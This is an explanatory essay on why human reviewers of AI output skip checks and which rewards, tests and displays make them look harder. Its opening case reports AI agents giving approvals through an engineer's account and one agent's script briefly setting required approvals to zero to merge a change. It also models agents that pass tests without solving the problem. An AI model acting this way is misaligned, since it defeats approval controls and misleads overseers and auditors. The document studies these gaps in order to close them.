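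Organisations often require a second person's approval so that no one can make an important change alone. AI agents can satisfy such a rule on paper without anyone reading the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines 12 weeks of software development at Bashi AI, a London credit-analysis software start-up where Manji is technical lead. The company was preparing for an outside audit of its controls and wanted to show that every code change had a second person's approval.

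From 3 October 2026, programmers could add code to the main version only with approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding routine updates by a bot, which Manji counted separately, all 263 changes over the next two weeks had this approval. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an AI agent acting through Manji's account. GitHub, which hosts the code, recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change also carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on it.

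Some of these approvals passed on Manji's decision, while others rested on an agent's own review. Manji kept no record of which were which, so an auditor who counted approvals could not have known how many people had looked. For the same reason, the 71 cases don't show that 71 human decisions were missing.

The engineers' own approvals also relied on agents. One engineer had agents read the code, run the tests and draft a review, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. Manji warns that someone who works this way may share the agents' blind spots. Both engineers thought their reviews were most useful when they tested the code against something outside the change, such as real data or extreme values. One found a test that had passed in the automatic checks but failed in three of five runs.

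Agents could remove the approval rule because they worked through an account with permission to change it. Shortly before the stricter period began, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, added a change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, denying them access to approval settings, and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use. The study covers one company with three engineers, so the 27% may not be typical, but any team whose agents share its members' accounts could have the same gap in its records.

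Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires at least two people to check each match from certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. These people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must separately verify and confirm the match before the organisation acts on it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

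How much the second person helps depends on whether the two people judge separately. Suppose 5% of matches are wrong and each person recognises 70% of the wrong ones. If the two judge independently, they confirm a wrong match in 0.45% of all cases. If the second person simply accepts the first one's verdict, the figure is 1.5%, the same as for one person. The article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first verdict before deciding. An organisation that wants the lower figure should have both people record their verdicts before seeing each other's, through accounts that no AI agent can use.

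## When the overseer saves the effort and others bear the loss

The 0.83% threshold in the worked example assumes that whoever pays $10 for a check also gains the $2,000 that each caught error saves. Often, someone else gains. Suppose a freelance reviewer earns a fee per output, so she bears the $10 cost of her time for each check, but she bears only 5% of the loss from an error and customers bear the rest. An error costs her $100, so her threshold is $10 / (0.6 × $100), or about 17%. At any error rate between 0.83% and 17%, she does best to approve outputs unread, although checking them would benefit her and the customers taken together.

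If 5% of outputs are wrong, checking 1,000 outputs costs the overseer $10,000 and prevents $60,000 in losses, but only $3,000 of those losses would be hers. Not checking therefore saves her $7,000 and costs the customers $57,000. The error rate above which checking is worthwhile for her rises quickly as her share of the loss falls.

| Share of the loss she bears | Her loss per error | Her threshold |
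|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2,000 | 0.83% |
| 50% | $1,000 | 1.7% |
| 20% | $400 | 4.2% |
| 5% | $100 | 17% |
| 1% | $20 | 83% |

### How the gap arises

The reviewer's share of the cost matters as much as her share of the loss. Her own threshold is

(her share of the cost / her share of the loss) × c / (d × L)

A $10 check may take only 50 cents' worth of a salaried reviewer's own effort, because her employer pays for the time. If she also bears 5% of the loss, the two shares are equal and her threshold is again 0.83%. A daily target for approved outputs upsets this balance, because each check delays the work on which her manager judges her. One department may set the target while another handles the complaints, and the reviewer may have changed jobs before anyone finds an error.

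Reviewers can also check too much. If the same salaried reviewer expected to lose $2,000 of her own money for each missed error, she would check whenever the error rate was above about 0.04%. At an error rate of 0.1%, she would check everything, although each check would cost $10 and save only $1.20 on average.

A contract between firms can move the loss back to the supplier, for example by requiring it to compensate customers for errors. That works less well when customers can't trace an error to its source, and it does nothing for people who have no contract with the supplier. One supplier's mistake can also affect many people at once. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, cites a study that detected network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals immediately after a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike.

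### When firms buy too much verification

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, shows that firms don't necessarily check their AI systems too little, even when others bear some of the loss. In his model, each firm owns some AI capacity, and an AI agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without solving the problem behind them. The agent's objective combines the firm's profit with a score for the unauthorised task. Diverting capacity reduces the firm's output and raises the chance of a common loss that hits every firm. Each firm is too small to affect that chance noticeably, so it ignores this part of the harm.

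Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make the score harder to earn. Suppose first that there is no risk of a common loss. A firm that verifies more on its own gets more useful work from its agent, and wages stay the same. But when every firm verifies more, they all compete for a fixed number of workers, so wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which pushes the agents back towards the unauthorised task. Verification therefore reduces diversion by less than each owner expected. Owners buy too much of it, and people would be better off if all firms cut it slightly.

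When diversion can cause a shared loss, one firm's verification also protects the others. This benefit may or may not outweigh the effect on wages, so firms may buy too little verification or too much.

Pinter finds that people would be better off if all firms spent slightly less on AI capacity and put the money into verification, even when adding verification without cutting capacity would not help. In his example, the agents divert about 37% of capacity. His formulas imply that cutting capacity by 1% and spending the money on verification would reduce diverted capacity by about 2.7% and leave useful capacity almost unchanged. In effect, firms give up capacity that the agents would have diverted anyway, and the risk of a common loss falls. In this example, the same increase in verification without the cut in capacity would also help, but only about half as much.

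The result holds under these conditions:

- The agents divert some capacity, and diversion raises the risk of a common loss.
- Firms have already chosen the combination of capacity and verification that is most profitable for them.
- The shift is small, and all firms make it together.
- Risk doesn't feed on itself too strongly. A common loss reduces profit but not the agent's score, so a higher risk encourages more diversion. If firms and agents expect one more unit of diversion in total, this must lead to less than one further unit.

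A subsidy for verification would not necessarily have the same effect, because firms might respond by changing their capacity in some other way. Pinter has no measurements of how much capacity real agents divert. He asked four language models for plausible values, and their central answers implied between 1% and 7%. The argument about wages depends on a whole economy changing at once, so it doesn't give any single company a reason to check less.

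### Who should pay for a wrong recommendation

The usual remedy for the gap is liability. If the person who decides whether to look must pay for all the harm, she has reason to look whenever the expected harm this would prevent, to anyone, outweighs the effort. With AI, however, both a system's user and its developer can prevent errors, and making one of them pay weakens the other's reason to take care.

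*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models this choice. A professional chooses between a safe course, which earns nothing, and a risky one, which earns money but may harm other people. An AI system tells him whether the risky course looks safe. Its answer is right if its information is sound, but right only half the time if it is hallucinating. The professional can spend effort double-checking the answer, which exposes some hallucinations. If he finds one, he knows that the answer is worthless, but still doesn't know whether the risky course is safe.

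If the numbers behind one of the paper's illustrations are read as thousands of dollars, they could describe an engineer deciding whether to build a design. Building it earns him $4,000, but there is a 30% chance it is unsafe. An unsafe design does $20,000 of harm to others and $4,000 of damage to his reputation. A check costs $200 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. What he does after the system gives a favourable answer depends on who is liable and how often the system's information is sound.

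| How often the information is sound | If the engineer is liable | If the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 14% of the time | Doesn't build | Builds without checking |
| 14% to 89% | Checks, and builds if he finds no hallucination | Builds without checking |
| More than 89% | Builds without checking | Builds without checking |

When the engineer is liable, he bears the whole loss, so his choices are also the best ones for society. If the developer is liable instead, the engineer risks only his reputation. Even without advice, his expected reputational loss is 30% of $4,000, or $1,200, which is less than he earns by building.

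Liability has the opposite effect on the developer. Buyers in the model can't see how much a developer has invested in accuracy, so they won't pay extra for it, and a developer who isn't liable invests nothing. A liable developer invests to reduce the damages it pays. With the illustration's numbers, making the engineer liable works better if the information is sound between 14% and about 65% of the time before any investment. Above that, making the developer liable works better, because improving the system is worth more than the engineer's checks. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves, and that making the user liable can be better only where it leads people to check.

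Good checking can also make a liable developer less careful. If users catch 80% of hallucinations, the developer avoids 80% of the damages without improving the system. A professional who cares strongly about his reputation may avoid a useful system altogether if he expects not to check its output, because a failure would still damage his name.

A compromise is to make the user, here the engineer, liable unless he checks the system's information, in which case the developer is liable. This produces more checking than either of the other rules, but some of it is useless. Suppose a court can confirm that the engineer checked but not what he found. He would then check any system whose information is sound no more than about 95% of the time, but he would build the design even after finding a hallucination, because checking shifts the liability to the developer.

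If buyers could see how accurate each system was, making the user liable would be enough to get both decisions right, because developers could charge more for better systems. Independent testing would therefore strengthen the case for making users liable. The model also assumes that whoever is liable can pay. An individual reviewer could not pay for a $20 million accident. If her employer pays instead, it still has to get her to check.

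### Blame without the power to intervene

A reviewer may also take the blame for errors she had little chance of preventing. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the technology's reputation instead of the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators thought the reactor had too much water and shut off pumps that were cooling it. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had left a recurring fault in the pipes for weeks instead of shutting the reactor down.

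Rules that define when a system is working correctly can leave its human operator as the only one to blame. Aviation rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When Air France Flight 447's airspeed sensors iced over in 2009, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who misread the situation, and all 228 people on board died. Because the autopilot had met its standard, only the pilots appeared to have failed.

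In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that automatic braking had been switched off.

The people in these cases did make mistakes, and Elish is writing about public blame rather than court judgments. Operators also do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known.

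Blame alone may not lead to better checking. Suppose a reviewer must answer for the full $2,000, but her screen shows so little that she can spot only 1% of errors. Her inspection threshold is then $10 / (0.01 × $2,000), or 50%. If the system acts before she can stop it, inspecting prevents none of the loss, however much of it she bears.

People also feel less responsible when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone and had up to seven seconds to choose what it should do in an emergency. The screen listed six actions, and an AI system let participants select from all six, four, two or just one of them, depending on their group. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. Those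 with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six.

Everyone could also reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might add such pseudo-choices to make an overseer seem responsible. A user who must either approve an agent's command or abandon the whole job may be in a similar position. The study measured feelings after a simulation with no real consequences, so it doesn't show whether people who feel less responsible also check less.

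### Choosing not to know

So far, the overseer has avoided looking because it takes effort or because others bear the loss, but some people decline information even when it is free. Dana, Weber and Kuang studied this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007) with a game in which one player chooses how much money two people receive. Option A gives the chooser $6 and the other person $1, while option B gives them $5 each. When choosers knew these payoffs, 74% took B, giving up $1 so that the other person would get $4 more.

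Other choosers knew only their own payments. There was a 50% chance that the other person's payments were swapped, which made A better for both. Choosers could find out by clicking a button, but about half didn't. When the two people's interests did conflict, only 37% of these choosers took B.

Clicking a button takes a little effort, which might have deterred some people. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) therefore had choosers open one of two folders, so that finding out took no more effort than staying ignorant. 53% stayed ignorant, and the share making the fair choice fell from 78% to 22%. The study had only 54 participants, and only half of them made choices that affected anyone.

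Good's theorem helps explain why this is odd. A chooser who cares only about money has no use for the information, because option A always pays her more. A chooser who would give up $1 to help someone else should want to know whether she needs to. Many people seem to be in neither group. They act fairly when they know the facts, but would rather avoid having to.

The average effect is smaller than these two experiments suggest. A meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), *Ignorance by choice*, covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. It finds that 40% of participants avoid easily obtained information about how their actions affect others, and that the chance to avoid it reduces altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points.

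Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested whether people do the same with AI. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender, deciding how to allocate real $10,000 loans between unemployed applicants. They could see an AI system's prediction of who would repay and, separately, an explanation of how it reached that prediction. About 80% looked at the prediction but only about 45% at the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

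Reading an explanation takes effort, so not everyone who skipped it was avoiding unwelcome news. Better evidence comes from comparing participants who received a fixed bonus with those who received one only if the loans were repaid. The second group had more reason to learn everything about the risk, and they looked at the predictions more often. But they were about nine percentage points more likely to avoid the explanations. This difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the applicants' race and gender. These participants seem to have been avoiding evidence of discrimination, which would have made the profitable choice harder to justify. When explanations showed that the system had penalised women or non-white applicants, participants were more likely to override it.

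Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* summarises a study in which participants could penalise loan officers who had followed biased recommendations. They imposed penalties 51% higher on officers who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

People can also turn down useful information by mistake. In Chan's second experiment, an AI system rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the applicant had not worked for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. They then found out that the applicant had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional qualification. This made the explanation more useful, because participants could disregard the rating if the gap was the reason for it. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% when the researchers took them through this reasoning. An overseer who ignores an explanation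 may therefore have failed to see its value, and showing her how to use it could be enough to change her mind.

### Wilful blindness

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat people who deliberately avoided learning a fact as though they had known it. The US Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that the person must believe there is a high probability that the fact is true, and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. In that case, a company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents without telling him that it was a copy. The Court found that this was wilful blindness, and said that recklessness or negligence would not have been enough.

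A manager could meet both requirements if she has had several complaints about an AI system paying invoices twice and tells her staff not to search the payment log. A manager who has received no complaints and has never thought of duplicate payments would meet neither, even if her suppliers and customers lost just as much. The doctrine can therefore discourage an overseer from taking a first look, because a small random sample might give her grounds for suspicion. She could then no longer safely avoid finding out more.

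The first requirement is also hard to apply to rare errors. If 2% of payments are wrong, a manager who approves 1,000 unread can be almost certain that some are wrong, even though each one is probably correct. She may therefore count as believing in a "high probability" of error if the case concerns the whole batch, but not if it concerns one payment.

People who suspected nothing can still be negligent, because the law judges them by what a reasonable person would have done. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Under this test, skipping an inspection that catches only some errors is negligent if c is less than p × d × L, where L includes everyone's loss. The freelance reviewer who bears 5% of the loss would fail the test at an error rate of 5%,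 because she skipped a $10 check that would have prevented an average loss of $60. But a court has to estimate the error rate to apply the test, and an overseer who never inspected anything may have left little evidence of it.

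## Rewards, tests and tools that have made reviewers look harder

An employer can change how carefully people review without changing who is legally liable for errors. Reviewers have more reason to check if they gain more from each error they catch, or if checking takes less time. Some designs also make skipped checks easier to notice.

### Planting known errors

Because rewarding correct outputs is expensive, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers to catch them.

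1. The employer announces what share of outputs will be sentinel tasks, ρ, and the bonus for correcting one, b.
2. For each output, software decides at random, with probability ρ, whether to make it a sentinel. If so, it shows the reviewer a wrong answer whose correct version the employer already has.
3. The reviewer, who can't tell which outputs are sentinels, decides how carefully to check.
4. The employer pays b for each sentinel he corrects.

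With q(e) again the chance that he catches an error, he works up to the point where a little more effort would cost him as much as it earns:

ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

The AI system's error rate, p, does not appear in this equation. In the simple case used earlier, where q(e) is e and effort costs e²/2, his best effort is

e = ρ × b

With ρ at 5% and b at $10, his optimal effort is 0.5, so he catches half of the sentinels and half of the real errors. His average bonus is 5% × 0.5 × $10, or 25 cents per output, compared with $49.75 for rewarding correct outputs at a 1% error rate. The effort costs him 12.5 cents, so he ends up 12.5 cents better off than if he checked nothing. He would make the same effort if the error rate fell to 0.1%.

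A bounty for each real error he caught would also cost 25 cents per output on average, but the employer would have to keep raising it as the system improved, to $500 at an error rate of 0.1%. The employer would also need to know the error rate to set the bounty, and would have to verify each correction.

Preparing sentinels also costs money. At $5 each, planting them in 5% of outputs adds another 25 cents per output, bringing the total to 50 cents. That total stays the same as errors become rarer, but the benefit of checking falls. If an error costs $2,000, half effort is worth that much to the employer only while at least one output in 2,000 is wrong.

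The employer could save on preparation by planting sentinels in only 1% of outputs and paying $50 for each one caught. In the model, the reviewer would work just as hard. But a reviewer who dislikes risk would work less hard for a rare, large bonus, and people tend to miss a larger share of things they rarely see.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on two data-labelling problems, one with an opinion survey and one with protein data. It produced estimates as precise as those of the other methods they tried, for about 80% less money on the survey and 70% less on the proteins. But the reviewers were simulated, and chose their effort by the model's own formula. In a further simulation, the reviewers put in only 25% to 75% of the effort the formula predicted, and the scheme still did better than the alternatives. These results show that the scheme tolerates some mistakes about how people respond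 to bonuses, but they don't show how real reviewers would respond.

### Planted errors that reviewers recognise

An employer can make a sentinel by altering one of the AI system's answers, for example by changing a figure or moving the box drawn around an object in a photograph. This is easy to do in bulk, but the altered answer may not look like a mistake the system would make. A small change to a number may leave it close enough to count as correct, while a large one may be obvious.

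Real mistakes that people found and corrected in the past look more natural than invented ones, but an employer whose reviewers rarely check anything will have few to reuse. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing real and invented mistakes.

A reviewer who recognises the planted errors can collect the bonuses without checking anything else. Suppose half of them stand out at a glance because their wording is odd. Only about 2.6% of the remaining outputs then contain a planted error, so the reviewer's optimal effort falls from 0.5 to about 0.26. The employer now pays 31 cents per output instead of 25, because the reviewer collects the bonus on every obvious planted error. The test results also overstate how well he checks, since he catches 63% of the planted errors but only 26% of the real ones.

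A reviewer who could recognise every sentinel, or planted error, before starting to check would have no reason to examine anything else. Yin and colleagues think this is less of a problem in work such as proofreading, where finding a mistake takes most of the effort and correcting it takes little. In such work, a planted error can be easier to correct than a real one, as long as it is just as hard to find.

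A missed sentinel can also do the damage that reviewers are meant to prevent. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 50 sentinels, a reviewer working at half effort leaves 25 planted errors in place. Software therefore has to remove every sentinel before anyone uses the batch, and someone has to review the 50 real outputs that the sentinels replaced. Removing them in time is harder if colleagues can copy figures from a draft. With AI agents, the software also has to prevent planted commands from running. Anthropic did this in its study of permission prompts by changing only the text that testers saw.

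### Fake threats in airport X-rays

Airports have tested baggage screeners with fake threats during real work for at least 20 years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. The US Transportation Security Administration's page *Threat Image Projection* describes it as a daily test that keeps officers "focused and attentive".

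Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe threat image projection in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. When an officer presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the officer examines the image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. Fake threats exist only on the screen, so none can be left in a bag by mistake. EU rules require extra training for officers whose scores fall below a set level, and some airports also reward or penalise officers according to their scores.

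Evidence that this helps officers find more real threats is limited. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites earlier research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that did not. Officers also said it made the work more engaging. The paper gives no figure for the improvement, and performance data from the system are classified.

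There is better evidence that the scores reflect an officer's ability to detect real threats. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past them. An officer whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. On average, officers found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fake ones. An employer who uses sentinels to estimate d should therefore expect the estimate to be too high.

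The officers' average score also rose to about 90% over the four years. They may have become better at the job or learned to recognize the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations.

A score also needs many tests before it can distinguish good reviewers from poor ones. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake threats per officer were enough for a rough comparison when average scores were below 90%. For decisions about individual officers, such as whether to retrain them, they recommend a stricter standard, which took an average of 214 fake threats to meet. The average officer saw 345 in six months. But an expert who assesses 22 AI deliverables a week, the rate implied by OpenAI's GDPval figures, would see only about one sentinel a week if 5% were planted, and would take almost two years to reach 100.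 Individual scores are therefore more practical for quick, frequent checks than for long reviews.

### What planted targets teach people to look for

Laboratory experiments have measured how much planted targets help. In one of the four experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 81 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. The T and the O each appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. The students found 68.7% of these targets in a session without planted targets and 74.4% in a session with them, and false alarms stayed below 2%. Planted trials made up a quarter of the session with planted targets, a far higher share than at airports, so the students had to do a third more searches to achieve this gain.

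Most of the improvement was in finding the letter that the researchers planted more often. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the change for the other letter was too small to rule out chance. In another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that was never planted. Eye tracking suggested that this was because planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes but didn't lead them to examine more of the image before giving up.

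Sentinels may therefore improve detection only of the errors they resemble. If an employer plants wrong invoice totals, reviewers may get better at spotting wrong totals but still miss duplicate payments. Yin and colleagues' model leaves this problem out because it assumes that effort helps equally with planted and real errors. Real errors may be more alike than a T and an O, though, and the experiments didn't test whether planting many kinds of error helps people find others.

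Unrealistic images might also lead airport officers to look for the wrong thing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 images from an airport's system and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% when the system placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it placed the threat in a bag.

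These flaws made less difference than the ratings suggest. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 other officers on the same images. The officers' detection rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher for threats that lay at an odd angle to everything around them. Threats that seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, were not clearly easier to find. Because only about one image in six had the first flaw, removing it would raise the airport's overall miss rate for fake threats from 11.7% to just 12.8%.

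Fake threats can also make officers complacent about real ones. Officers who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system shows it contains no fake item. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests partly for this reason.

### Paying people to answer for themselves

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) tested a different reward, which needs no planted errors. They paid people extra for giving a correct answer themselves instead of accepting the AI system's.

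Their reasoning starts from the effort this takes. Let A be the chance that the AI system is right, H the chance that the person is right if she works it out herself, k the cost of her effort, and r how much more she earns for a correct answer than for a wrong one. She does best to accept the system's answer whenever

A ≥ H − k/r

If working out her own answer costs a reviewer 1 penny in effort and a correct answer earns her 6 pence, she should accept the system's answer even if her own would be up to 17 percentage points more likely to be right. A bonus for each correct answer of her own removes this bias if it equals the cost of her effort divided by her chance of being right. If she is right two-thirds of the time, that is 1.5 pence. A larger bonus makes her reject some of the system's answers that are more likely to be right than her own.

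In the experiment, 180 online participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI system's answer and its confidence, then either accepted that answer or chose their own. Participants in all three groups of 60 could earn at most £1.80 on top of a basic payment.

| | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
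| Bonus for a correct answer of one's own | None | 3p on every image | 6p when the AI system's confidence was low |
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI system's answer, but accuracy hardly changed. Holstein and colleagues report both changes in accuracy as statistically significant, though each was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and a difference that small between groups of 60 would normally be far from significant.

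The targeted bonus seems to have helped most on the images it was meant for, those that people usually classify better than the AI system, where accuracy rose from 50% to 57%. But participants also reported a greater mental load and completed fewer images. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 16 correct answers per person with standard pay, 17 with the flat bonus and 15 with the targeted one. The targeted bonus would therefore suit work in which avoiding errors matters more than reviewing many outputs.

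Some participants earned the bonus without thinking for themselves, by choosing to answer on their own and then entering the answer the AI system had just shown them. By the paper's measure, this happened 45% of the time with the flat bonus and 17% with standard pay. The measure probably includes people who reached the same answer themselves, but several participants said they had copied for the money. A bonus for sentinels is harder to collect this way, because copying the displayed answer means submitting the planted error.

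### Having to justify a decision

Reviewers may also check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. In 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students in a flight simulator that had an automated aid. Students who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events that the aid failed to report and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Expecting individual feedback had a similar effect on pairs of people who monitored a simulated chemical plant.

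In an earlier study of professional pilots, however, telling them that they would have to justify their performance made no clear difference, although those who already felt personally accountable checked the automation more often. Pilots may already expect to answer for their decisions, in which case another warning adds little. The same could be true of doctors or auditors who review AI outputs.

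This approach can be cheap because the employer needs to discuss only some decisions, as long as reviewers can't predict which. If a discussion takes $50 of staff time and the employer chooses 2% of outputs at random, the average cost is $1 per output. The discussion should cover what the reviewer examined as well as whether she was right. Otherwise, a reviewer who approved a correct output without reading it would have nothing to explain.

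### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

Pay and accountability matter even more when the reviewer's client would rather not hear about problems. In Gujarat, India, many factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution each year. These auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher.

The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator. They randomly chose about half of some 470 factories for a new auditing system. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random instead of letting them find their own clients. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers repeated a random selection of the readings soon afterwards, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on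 their accuracy.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn how much they polluted. The experiment introduced most of these changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

AI companies that choose and pay their own auditors create a similar conflict of interest, which random assignment and central payment could also reduce. Repeat checks may work less well for reviewers of individual AI outputs. False reports were common in Gujarat, so a few repeat measurements could expose a dishonest auditor. If only 1% of an AI system's outputs are wrong, rechecking 100 approvals would cover about one error. At $10 per repeat check, the employer would spend $1,000 and learn very little about whether the reviewer had looked.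 Five sentinels at $5 each would give more evidence for $25.

### Displays that make errors easier to find

These designs give people more reason to look, but an employer can also reduce the time that looking takes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied this with Magentic-UI, an AI agent that browses the web and shows its plan, actions and screenshots. Each of their three studies had 12 participants from a large technology company.

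In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display and often missed errors. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six of these attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

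The second study compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short written account with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, such as which ticket prices applied. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written account and 65% with the list. The list also took the longest to use. Each summary was used for different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake because it shows sensible steps without showing whether the agent carried them out correctly.

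In the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the agent's full record. Each participant judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. These results follow from the reported averages.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
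| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants rejected fewer correct answers. They caught exactly as many errors as before, though they found those errors about 15% faster. In the inspection threshold, the new display reduced c slightly and left d at 54%.

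The increase in confidence could cancel out this benefit. A participant who missed an error with the original display was unsure of the answer and might have checked it again before acting, but would be more likely to go ahead with the new display. The new display showed a green tick whenever the agent's record listed a requirement as met, even if the record was wrong. One participant said the tick made the agent seem "100% confident". Leaving a requirement unticked until the reviewer has opened the evidence might prevent some of the increase in confidence, though the study didn't test this.

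The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a moderate improvement. Participants could search the web during the test, and many repeated the task themselves, which probably helped them with both displays. The researchers wrote the lists and highlighted the evidence by hand, so a working product would need software that could do both reliably.

### Clear instructions compared with extra pay

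Clearer instructions can also save effort by telling people what to look for. One experiment with 307 people who label data for AI systems compared clear rules with vague standards, each with and without extra pay. People with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with vague standards. Extra pay also improved accuracy, and the group with both clear rules and extra pay did best, with 87.5% of its labels correct. Clear rules were the cheaper way to raise accuracy, and people found the work easier with them.

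A reviewer of AI-processed payments could be given a vague standard, such as "flag anything suspicious", or a clear rule, such as "flag any payment over $500 without an order number". The rule takes seconds to apply but misses a duplicate payment that has a valid order number. Also, the people in the experiment labelled data themselves instead of checking an AI system's labels, so they had no ready-made answer to accept.

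### How much of the evidence comes from AI oversight

Most evidence for these designs comes from other kinds of work.

| Design | Who took part | Were they checking an AI system's work? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel tasks with a bonus | Simulated reviewers | Only in simulation |
| Fake threats | Airport officers and students | No |
| Bonus for answering independently | 180 online participants | Yes, its answers about photographs |
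| Having to justify decisions | Students and pilots | No, older flight automation |
| Random assignment, central pay and repeat checks | Environmental auditors | No |
| Display of requirements and assumptions | 12 technology employees in the final study | Yes, an AI agent's answers |
| Clear rules | 307 data annotators | No |

In the two designs tested on people checking real AI outputs, the bonus made people answer for themselves and the display made them faster and more confident, but neither clearly helped them catch more errors overall. The largest improvement was in Gujarat, where auditors could already measure pollution accurately and mainly lacked a reason to report it. Incentives may help less when a reviewer reads an agent's code carefully and still can't see what is wrong with it.

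Permission prompts would be a good place to test sentinel tasks on real reviewers, because each prompt takes only seconds to read and software can prevent a planted command from running. If 3% of prompts were planted, an employee who answers 100 a day would see 100 sentinels in about seven weeks. The employer could plant commands that delete files, then run a few covert tests with commands that send data to an outside server. If employees caught more of the file-deleting commands but no more of the data-sending ones, they would have learned to recognise a particular danger without becoming more careful in general.

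## How legislatures, regulators and the public become informed

Legislators, regulators and voters get much of what they know about an AI company's systems from the company itself. An employer can plant errors in the work a reviewer checks because the employer controls what the reviewer sees, but legislators, regulators and voters have no such control over an AI company. They also have less time for each system than a user or a paid reviewer. A legislator must also vote on taxes, hospitals and defence, and few of her constituents would notice whether she had read a company's safety report.

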